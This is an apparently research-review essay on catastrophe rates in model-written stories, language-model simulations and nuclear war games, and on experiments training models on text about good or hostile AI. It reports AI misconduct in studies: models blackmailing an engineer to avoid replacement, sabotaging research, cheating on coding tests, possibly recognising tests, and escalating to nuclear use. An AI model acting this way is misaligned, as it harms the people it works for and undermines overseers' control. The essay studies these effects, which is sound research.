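People who write stories with a chatbot usually ask it to continue more than once. No controlled test seems to have counted catastrophes in stories continued many times, though there are good reasons to think the rate would rise as the story went on.

One is accumulation. Once a story has had a catastrophe, it always counts as having had one, even if the catastrophe ends. In an invented example, each instalment has a 5 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe if none is under way, and a 50 per cent chance of ending one that is.

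| Instalments | Stories that have had a catastrophe | Stories with one still under way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 9% |

The catastrophe rate keeps rising towards 100 per cent, but the unresolved rate soon levels off at

chance of starting / (chance of starting + chance of ending) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 9%

In this example the model's habits never change, but in practice they probably do. Chat models tend to finish the stories they start, so the first "continue" often arrives after the plot has been resolved. The model then has to invent new trouble, and once the heroine's own problem is over, trouble for the whole town is an easy next step. Each instalment also becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the model mentions a sealed laboratory in the second instalment, that detail sets up a disaster that it may write by the fifth.

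A researcher could test this by taking a story after three instalments, deleting the laboratory from one copy and having the model continue both copies many times. That would separate the threats the model follows up from the ones it would have introduced anyway.

The wording of the request also matters. Lantta asked for "another" future, and the darker answers that followed are poor evidence about what a model writes when told to "continue" the same story. Asking "What goes wrong next?" would hardly be open-ended, because it assumes that something goes wrong.

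At the other extreme, Anthropic repeatedly sent its model Claude Mythos Preview the single word "hi", and the model often responded with epic stories that ran for dozens of turns. The message contains no genre, date or threat, so any disasters in the stories come from the model and its own earlier turns. Coding the stories for mass harm would give an unusually clean measure of the effect of repeated requests alone.

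Ordinary users are less neutral. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot ended up behaving as they expected. The study was about conversation, but something similar could easily happen in a shared story. A user who suspects that the ship's computer is up to something will ask about it, and after a few rounds the story will probably put the crew in danger.

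## Simulated crises and societies run by language models

A simulation has no storyteller, unlike a story that a user and a chatbot take turns writing, where the chatbot decides most of what happens. Each character in a simulation is a separate run of a language model that receives only the information that character has seen. On each turn, the model chooses an action, and an ordinary computer program works out the consequences and reports them to the other characters. A catastrophe can therefore build up over many turns even though nobody has asked for a story about one.

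In a simulation of the fever in Dorothy's town, one model would play Dorothy, others would play the nurse and the mayor, and a program would track who was infected. The fever killed a fifth of the county in one sentence of the story, but in the simulation it would spread through the characters' choices, even if none of them wanted it to. For instance, Dorothy might keep the library open because her readers begged her to. A rescue would also take more work, since someone would have to spend turns building the filter and no author would ensure a good ending.

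Characters in a simulation can't catch a fever unless the designer has programmed one, so the events reflect the designer's taste for drama instead of a storyteller's.

### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten characters each for 15 days. Four models each played all the characters in one town and shared the parts in the fifth. Characters could choose from more than 120 actions, such as voting, writing a blog, hugging, punching, stealing and setting fire to a building. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson. Characters constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge it, and died if it ran out. The others could also vote to remove a character.

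| Model playing the characters | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 (after about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 (within seven days) | 2 |

The crime counts come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own post about the experiment. The figure for the mixed town is doubtful because Akkil and colleagues give 237.

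Crime had little to do with death. Gemini's characters committed 683 crimes and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's committed two and all died because they failed to do what would have kept them alive. Characters in this world run out of energy if they do nothing, so the GPT-5-mini town ended much as it would have if its characters had never acted.

Akkil and colleagues define collapse as fewer than half of the original characters still operating before the 15 days end. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but the researchers apply the label only to Grok's. They call GPT-5-mini's town dysfunctional, although their definition of that category requires an intact population. Because the researchers assigned these labels themselves, one to each town, the number of survivors is a safer basis for counting catastrophes.

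The instructions also pushed the characters towards conflict. They told the "conflict mediator" to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontation as one way. They listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to gain influence, followed by a reminder that violence was a crime. In Grok's town the first fight broke out within hours, between the conflict mediator and an intelligence specialist whose instructions included "take what you can". All five towns had the same instructions, so these don't explain why the towns differed, though they may well explain why some had so much crime.

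Neighbours also seem to affect how characters behave. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the actions of Grok's characters in the all-Grok town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. The assignment of roles could explain part of the drop, because in the mixed town Grok played only three of the ten roles and Gemini played the conflict mediator. Neighbours may also make a character behave worse. Kade, a character played by Claude, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini character burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded with a threat and two thefts. A story written by a single model lacks this kind of influence because the same model writes every character.

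Characters in the towns had to build their own technological remedies. They could write new tools in code, but each tool needed a town vote and a code review before use. Across all five towns, the characters registered two tools and used them nine times in total, to little effect. Claude's characters relied on legislation instead, adding 32 articles to their town's constitution. A model can add an invention to a story in one sentence, so its remedy share could easily be much higher in stories than in a simulation.

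Each row of the table describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran every set-up several times and report that the overall pattern held, but they used the cheaper versions of these models and make no statistical claims about the models' ranking. If "several" meant five, and everyone in Claude's town survived all five times, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as about 50 per cent.

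### War games

War games give the models far more destructive options than the towns did, where the worst available crime was arson. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), those models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

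Nuclear use was common in Payne's own experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a threat of strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
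|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's games differed from those of 2024 and had rules that reward escalation, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models are more warlike. Each turn, both sides simultaneously choose an action from a list that runs from surrender to a full nuclear launch. The side with the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. The conditions for winning don't take civilian deaths into account. A player who stays peaceful against an aggressive opponent will therefore lose, whereas a novelist can let restraint succeed. The scenarios were also extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation, as Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out.

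The program itself caused some of the worst outcomes. To imitate the confusion of war, it replaced nuclear-level actions with ones up to three steps higher, with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent each time. At 10 per cent, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program replaced a less extreme action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

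One of Payne's results is harder to attribute to the list of actions, which included eight kinds of concession. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, and the most conciliatory action any model took was to return to its starting position. The scoring discouraged concessions, but people who are losing a war do sometimes make them.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances in games without one. Two of those six were opposite sides of a single 40-turn game in which neither side went beyond nuclear threats and posturing. Claude's typical peak level of escalation was about the same in both kinds of game. The deadline games also had different plots, including a regime fighting for survival and a country afraid of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate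 the effect of time. A cleaner test would run the same scenario twice, changing only the sentence that announces the deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, varied a simulated crisis one change at a time, though with only a few runs of each version. In the first version, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a border dispute and set their own aims. They avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

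The new weapons appeared in the second version, but the players left them alone until Red had a reason to use them. A reader who knew the rule of Chekhov's gun would have expected trouble in the second version. If stories work the same way as the game, a prompt that gives a character an uncompromising goal may lead to war more often than one that mentions a missile. Nobody seems to have tested this.

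Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed escalation on training text that is full of coercion and deterrence theory and covers backing down much less. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives are responsible instead, but stress that they had too few runs to settle the matter. The two explanations could both be right, since a player told to win may still draw on its training text for ideas about how to win. League and Dawson's players also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, which may also help explain why they escalated less than Payne's.

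The names of the countries in a simulated crisis can affect what a model does. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that only a strike killing 1,000 enemy civilians could prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. This was an informal test of one scenario, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show the pattern, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an invented country, the usual choice in these games, is neutral. The scenario also shows how much a designer can decide in advance, because 1,000 people die whatever the model does.

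Larger tests of single decisions now exist. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents such a test as a way to compare how models answer questions about nuclear policy. Researchers can use tests like these to see what a model would advise at a given moment in a crisis, but not whether its earlier decisions would have led to that moment.

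### Choosing a catastrophe and narrating one

These results don't measure how often catastrophes occur in the stories models write. It is also unclear whether the harm in a war game comes from the model, because the designer includes a nuclear launch among the options but the player doesn't have to choose it. A storyteller can destroy a city to give the plot a crisis, without suggesting that anyone should do so, whereas a player who destroys one usually expects to gain something. A model could therefore write many catastrophes in stories but choose few in games, or the reverse.

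Gemini 3 Flash appears in three of the studies, which allows a rough comparison across them. It wrote the bleakest settings in StoryScope, committed the most crimes in the simulated towns and made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in Payne's games. That looks like a consistent tendency, but Claude's results are more mixed. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the stories that escalated least and ran the most peaceful town, while the older Sonnet 4 reached tactical nuclear use more often than either of the other two models. This could be because the versions differ, or because running a town differs from fighting over a border.

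The models may also treat a war game as only a game in which nobody will die, and launch missiles as casually as people do in a board game. League and Dawson note that even human players have a strong bias towards action that people don't show in reality. This possibility is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. It matters less for stories, because they are openly invented too, although a player tries to win and a storyteller doesn't have to.

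### What a neutral simulation would need

A neutral simulation would start on an ordinary day like Dorothy's, with no crisis, no deadline and no order to win. The characters' instructions wouldn't recommend conflict, and no scoring would reward harm. The researchers would switch off random accidents or count the resulting catastrophes separately.

The list of actions is the hardest part of the simulation to design. If it contains no weapons, there can't be much of a war, but if it does, the characters may use them simply because they are available. Free-form moves avoid the list, but then something has to decide what each move leads to. If a language model decides, its narrative habits can again shape the outcomes. Fixed rules or human referees would prevent this but require more work from the researchers.

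The researchers should also run the same world with characters that do nothing or act at random. If the town dies out every time nobody acts, as it presumably would in Emergence World, then the death of a town run by a model is weak evidence that the model tends to be destructive. Human players under the same rules would provide another baseline. Each town counts as only one observation, so the researchers would need about 60 runs without a collapse to bring the highest plausible collapse rate down to 6 per cent.

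To compare the simulation with fiction, the researchers could give the same model a description of the town on its first day and ask for a story about the next 15 days. Coders would then answer the same questions about the stories and the simulation's logs. If the town died out more often in the stories, the model as a storyteller would be adding catastrophes that its characters' own choices don't cause. If it died out more often in the simulation, the model's more cheerful stories would be a poor guide to what its characters do there.

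## Experiments that train models on text about AI

The training data of language models includes a great deal of text about hostile AI, from film synopses to forum posts by people who worry about it. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner argued that this text might make models misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways that go against their developers' intentions. He called this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment". In his account, a model trained on many examples of AIs lying and scheming learns to predict such behaviour from AIs in general. Post-training then teaches the model that it is an AI, so it may start to behave in the same way.

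The hypothesis is that text about hostile AI leads a model to write the rogue AI plot more often, and also makes it more likely to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Either effect could occur without the other. A model could learn the plot thoroughly and use it only in fiction. It could also write gentle stories, like the chat models in Beguš's study, and still behave badly when it has access to a company's email.

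The two claims would be hard to separate if a model treated a real situation as a story to continue. If the model manages an office inbox that reads like the opening of a thriller, the most likely continuation may be a threat, and the software around the model will send it. Anthropic's researchers think this is roughly what happened in their blackmail tests.

Almost all of the experiments test conduct. Applying their results to stories about the future is therefore an inference.

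### Models that differ only in text about AI

The cleanest experiment comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, nearly all of it ordinary web pages, and varied only the text about AI. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is small by current standards. There were four main versions:

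- one with the usual amount of text about AI
- one with almost all of that text filtered out
- one with the usual text plus "negative" documents, in which an AI does the wrong thing
- one with the usual text plus "positive" documents, in which an AI does the right thing.

The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. Other language models wrote them in forms such as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries. One positive document is a pitch for the film *The Watcher Within*, in which an AI named Astra checks another AI's code in a data centre and chooses honesty over deception.

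The filter used a list of words to discard any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or OpenAI, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". It removed 9.3 per cent of the main training text. It also removed 7.9 per cent of a smaller set used in the last stage of training, including a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common triggers.

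To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each one describes a situation and offers the AI two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the added documents to match those questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to questions the documents did not cover.

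The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the last column have been through identical post-training and have a system prompt that describes them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% | 28% |
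| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative documents only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Positive documents only at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The positive documents had by far the most consistent effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45 per cent to 9, worked nearly as well on the textbook questions, and kept most of their advantage after post-training. But the textbook questions are only a modest test of how well the effect generalises, because they use the same two-choice format and are also about AIs in high-stakes situations.

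The evidence that negative text does harm is less clear. The model trained with negative documents throughout chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so this model looks much like one that can't tell which action an AI would take. It also did no worse than the usual model on the textbook questions. Adding a tenth as many negative documents, only at the very end of training, had a much larger effect. That model chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time on the textbook questions.

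After post-training, the model trained on negative documents throughout made misaligned choices 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the usual model. The simple version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early. Models exposed to it late remained worse than the usual one. Fiction about rogue AI is presumably scattered throughout the web text that companies use, so the model trained on negative documents throughout is the closer match, but natural text differs from these documents in so many ways that I would not rely on the comparison.

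The filtered model most directly supports the hypothesis, because nobody wrote special documents for it. Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. But the filter removed almost everything about AI, so the drop could come from losing science fiction, news, safety research or all of them together. Each version was also trained only once, because a run costs about $35,000, so some of the difference between any two versions could be luck.

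Tice and colleagues also trained models on fiction alone. One set of texts contained 5,219 out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous character with a made-up name. Models trained on either set made far more misaligned choices than those trained on the positive documents. The researchers point out that most of a long story is plot and scenery, and that the good AI was often not the main character. The stories were also much less like the test questions than the documents were, which may be the main reason for the difference.

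### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026 researchers at OpenAI repeated part of this experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three copies of the model. After general training, one copy received 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another received 230,000 of the negative documents, and the third received neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

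As expected, of the three copies, the one trained on positive documents did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and the one trained on negative documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven tests of the models' answers in chat, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to draw deceptive replies. On five of the seven, the copies trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same. The copy trained on positive documents behaved better on the blackmail test, while the copy trained on negative documents behaved better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by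 cheating, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

The two studies therefore agree where they measured the same thing, but they differ on how useful the method is likely to be. Several features of the experiments could explain that difference. OpenAI's model was more capable, reasoned before it answered, and went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used only about 340 million tokens of documents, which its researchers say may be too few.

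In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. If negative documents can improve a model's behaviour, the subject of the text may matter more than its moral. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any text about AI safety makes the issue more prominent to the model, so later training can build on it. They also raise the less encouraging possibility that such documents help a model recognise when it is being tested.

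The same could apply to fiction. A model trained on a few hundred thousand documents about AIs in tense situations might put an AI in more of its stories, whether or not the AI turns out to be good, but nobody has checked this.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic has trained models on stories to reduce blackmail in the test with the engineer's affair, and found that the stories help. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

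The scenario was deliberately dramatic. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In the technical account *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, and concluded that post-training had mostly failed to prevent it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses to read and send email. They think that in the unfamiliar agentic setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from general text about how an AI in such a story behaves.

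A small experiment with names fits this account. In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as the character called Claude, and less of that good behaviour carried over to AIs with other names.

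Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They gave a base model Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail test and others like it.

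A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers added about 12,000 stories to a training set of documents about the constitution. In the stories, which narrate an AI's inner life as well as its actions, the AI shows what the researchers call good "mental health", for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone, so a rate of 30 per cent would fall to between 10 and 23 per cent.

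Anthropic's most quoted figure, a fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, comes from training on a large set of documents and stories together, so only part of the fall can be credited to the stories.

Fiction helped here but did little for Tice and colleagues, which may be because the stories, models and tests were all different. Anthropic's 12,000 stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, or a little under 2,000 words, and stayed close to the AI's reasoning. The rewritten books averaged about 169,000 tokens, much of it presumably about other things. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of their stories matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Training another copy of the model on stories about kind people would show whether the characters need to be AIs.

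The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's experiment the differences mostly disappeared outside the original questions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's targeted mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents also described a whole character, while Tice and colleagues' documents mostly described single decisions. Either difference could explain the different results, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

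A model that scores zero on the blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

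### Was science fiction the cause?

Anthropic's public statements about the cause were stronger than its experiments supported. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Press coverage was less cautious, as in the Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

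The claim has three parts, and the evidence gets weaker with each:

1. The blackmail came from general training text, not from rewards in post-training.
2. The text responsible was about AI, not about people.
3. That text was largely fiction.

Reasonable evidence supports the first. When Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas faulty rewards should have made it rise. Changing the model's expectations with documents and stories also changed its behaviour, even though the later training stayed the same.

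The second part is harder to support. General text contains many examples of people committing blackmail and of employees fighting dismissal. A model could have learned from these what a cornered character does with a compromising email, even without stories about AIs like HAL. The experiment with names doesn't settle this, because a model that drops the Claude character might then play either a fictional AI or a desperate office worker.

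The success of the good stories also doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. In another remedy, Anthropic trained the model on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with far less text than the stories needed, but it would be implausible to conclude that the model had blackmailed people because it had read too little good advice. The fact that this remedy worked better doesn't rule out science fiction as the cause either.

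Researchers have to remove the suspected text from the training data to test whether it is the cause. Only Tice and colleagues have done this, and their result suggests that text about AI contributes to misaligned choices, at least in small models answering two-choice questions. Their filter didn't separate fiction from other text, so the third part of Anthropic's claim remains a plausible guess.

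### Single stories and filtering

If the hypothesis is right, people who write about dangerous AI might seem to be making it more likely. The blog Marginal Revolution made a mild version of this point in response to Anthropic's announcement, saying that the social return to a positive world view had never been higher.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become misaligned, and some readers objected that publishing it could help bring that about. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current, the group replies that one more story would make very little difference. Tice and colleagues used all of *AI 2027* as a source for their questions.

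The arithmetic supports this, since a 5,000-word story is about 6,500 tokens, or one part in 85 million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. It would take about 850,000 such stories to match the documents they added throughout training. Large companies train on far more text. The group makes an exception for a scenario that proved unusually accurate, because a future AI might recognise itself in that story.

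This answers the charge against any single author, but not the concern about the genre as a whole. On that concern, the AI Futures Project argues that post-training matters much more than general text. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It even seemed to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text doesn't reflect. The group also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Claude became more likely to cheat on tasks after training on fake documents that described it as often cheating, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

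One reader replied that the AI Futures Project's view was too dismissive, because a model may fall back on characters from its general training when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. The blackmail tests later gave this reply some support, since Claude had been trained for chat and misbehaved when acting as an agent. OpenAI's results fit the project's view better. Both could be right about different situations, in which case general text would matter most in the situations that post-training covers least.

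The group's other answer is that if the problem turns out to be serious, companies should clean their data, for example by leaving out stories of misaligned AI. That would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop writing them. The post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is an idea that makes itself true) weakly supports leaving out fiction about AIs like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, but not leaving out arguments about why AI might be dangerous. A model could still learn from accounts of the Spanish conquest of the Americas that the strong sometimes overpower the weak, and with internet access it would find the missing arguments anyway.

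Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding positive documents is more effective than filtering. Filtering reduced misaligned choices to 31 per cent, while adding positive documents to unfiltered text reduced them to 9 per cent. Doing both reduced them to 4 per cent, but after post-training the combination was hardly better than the positive documents alone (7 per cent against 9). This fits the AI Futures Project's earlier remark that if bad stories can make an AI worse, a million good ones should make it better.

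Filtering might affect a model's fiction more than its conduct. A model that had never read about a rogue AI would presumably be unlikely to invent one, and a user who wanted a thriller about a murderous ship's computer might get a poor one. Adding positive documents would leave the old plots in the training text, so the model could still use them on request. Neither method would obviously make a model write about plagues less often.

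### A test that measures stories

None of these studies measured the stories their models tell. Tice and colleagues counted choices between two actions, OpenAI graded answers and agents' behaviour, and Anthropic counted blackmail and sabotage. Anthropic's base model wrote many stories about superintelligent AI, but its prompt specified how the AI in them should behave, so a low rate of rogue AI plots would show only that the model had followed the prompt.

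The missing test would take fairly little work, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. These include the four main versions and seven variants that combine filtering with positive documents or add documents only late in training. A researcher could have each model continue the same neutral story openings. The post-trained copies would suit this better, since small base models often fail to write a coherent story.

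Half of the openings could leave AI out, as Dorothy's does, to test whether training changes how often a model brings in a rogue AI unprompted. The other half could mention an ordinary AI, such as a catalogue system that helps Dorothy find books, to see what the model does with an AI that is already there. Coders who didn't know which version had written a story would then answer the same questions about mass harm and rogue AI as before.

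Researchers need to count rogue AI plots and catastrophes separately. Suppose that training on positive documents about AI reduced rogue AI plots from 10 per cent of stories to 3 per cent, but the catastrophe rate stayed at 20 per cent. The model would have replaced rogue AI with other causes of catastrophe, such as disease and war.

The test would need many story openings. If each version of the model wrote one story from each of 200 openings, a fall in rogue AI plots from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 openings, the margin would be a little over 2 points. More stories would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training each version only once.

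The same models could also answer the two-choice questions again, so that researchers could compare their choices with their stories. If the versions that made the most misaligned choices also wrote the most plots about rogue AI, the existing experiments would be much better evidence about the fiction models write. If the choices and plots were unrelated, researchers could no longer use one to predict the other.

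Finding out which kind of text matters would require new training runs. One set of documents could describe AIs that face no moral choice, to test OpenAI's suggestion that the subject alone has an effect. Two more sets could describe the same events, one as fiction and one as news, to test the least supported part of Anthropic's claim.

These experiments cover only catastrophes involving AI. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about pandemics, wars or climate collapse and then read their stories. The method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could train one copy of a model on a few million tokens about outbreaks that doctors contain early and a second copy on outbreaks that they don't, then compare how often disease spreads in the stories each one writes.

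## Effects of preference training and fine-tuning on story endings

Preference training could also change how a model's outbreak stories end, without further training on text about disease. Developers train chat models on ratings, and if raters tend to favour stories in which doctors contain the outbreak, training will make such endings more common. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in stories about the future. The closest studies look at fiction in general, and most of them measure quality, emotion or variety rather than how stories end.

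### Training on ratings

After a model has trained on example answers, it usually trains on preferences that people or other models supply, as *TaP* (2025) describes. This stage typically has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, such as two endings to Dorothy's story.
2. A person or another model picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict which answer the raters picked.
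4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the first model from moving too far from where it started.

Reward models commonly turn scores into predictions with this formula:

probability that raters pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each should be preferred half the time. An answer that scores about 0.4 higher than the other has a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the writing model directly on the pairs of answers.

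Ratings usually cover the whole story. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out that they record which story won but not why. If the story with the filter wins because its dialogue is better, training makes the filter slightly more likely too. Over many pairs this effect should even out, unless good dialogue and happy endings tend to occur together.

Researchers can ask raters about endings separately. For *End-to-end Story Plot Generator* (2023), raters compared 7,000 pairs of plots, each pair sharing a premise, and said which plot was more interesting, which had more suspense and which had the better ending. The researchers used the answers to train reward models and then the plot generator. The better ending may be a sad one, so somebody would have to label the endings as happy or sad to find out whether the raters preferred happy ones.

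A reward can change where a story goes. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (2021) took a small GPT-2 model trained on science fiction and rewarded it for sentences that moved the plot towards a chosen end goal. A reward can also specify the shape of the plot. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that based its reward on Tzvetan Todorov's theory of narrative, in which something disrupts a stable situation and a new stability follows. The fever and the filter fit that pattern much better than the surplus chair does. A reward like this might therefore both raise the catastrophe rate and lower the unresolved rate, though that is an inference.

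### How a small preference could become a strong default

The training in step 4 aims for a definite end point:

new probability of a story ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move further from its starting point.

Suppose a model writes hopeful and grim endings equally often, and raters pick the hopeful one 60 per cent of the time when the stories are otherwise equal. The odds that raters pick the hopeful ending are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. After training, the odds that the model writes a hopeful ending are 1.5 to the power of 1/β.

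| β | Hopeful endings | Chance that two stories end differently |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% |

In this example, raters picked the grim ending 40 per cent of the time, yet it almost disappears with the weakest penalty. Real training usually stops before this point, and real reward models make mistakes. Still, the example shows that a model can develop a strong default even when raters have only a mild preference.

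Preference training can lower the catastrophe rate even when raters don't mind catastrophes in themselves. Suppose that out of 100 stories, 80 have no catastrophe, 10 have one that somebody resolves, and 10 end in ruin. Raters don't mind a catastrophe that gets resolved, but they prefer any story that doesn't end in ruin to one that does, again by 60 to 40. With β at 0.2, the unresolved rate falls from 10 per cent to about 1. The catastrophe rate also falls, from 20 per cent to 12, because most of the probability that the ruined endings lose goes to stories with no catastrophe. A lower catastrophe rate after training would therefore be only weak evidence that raters dislike catastrophes.

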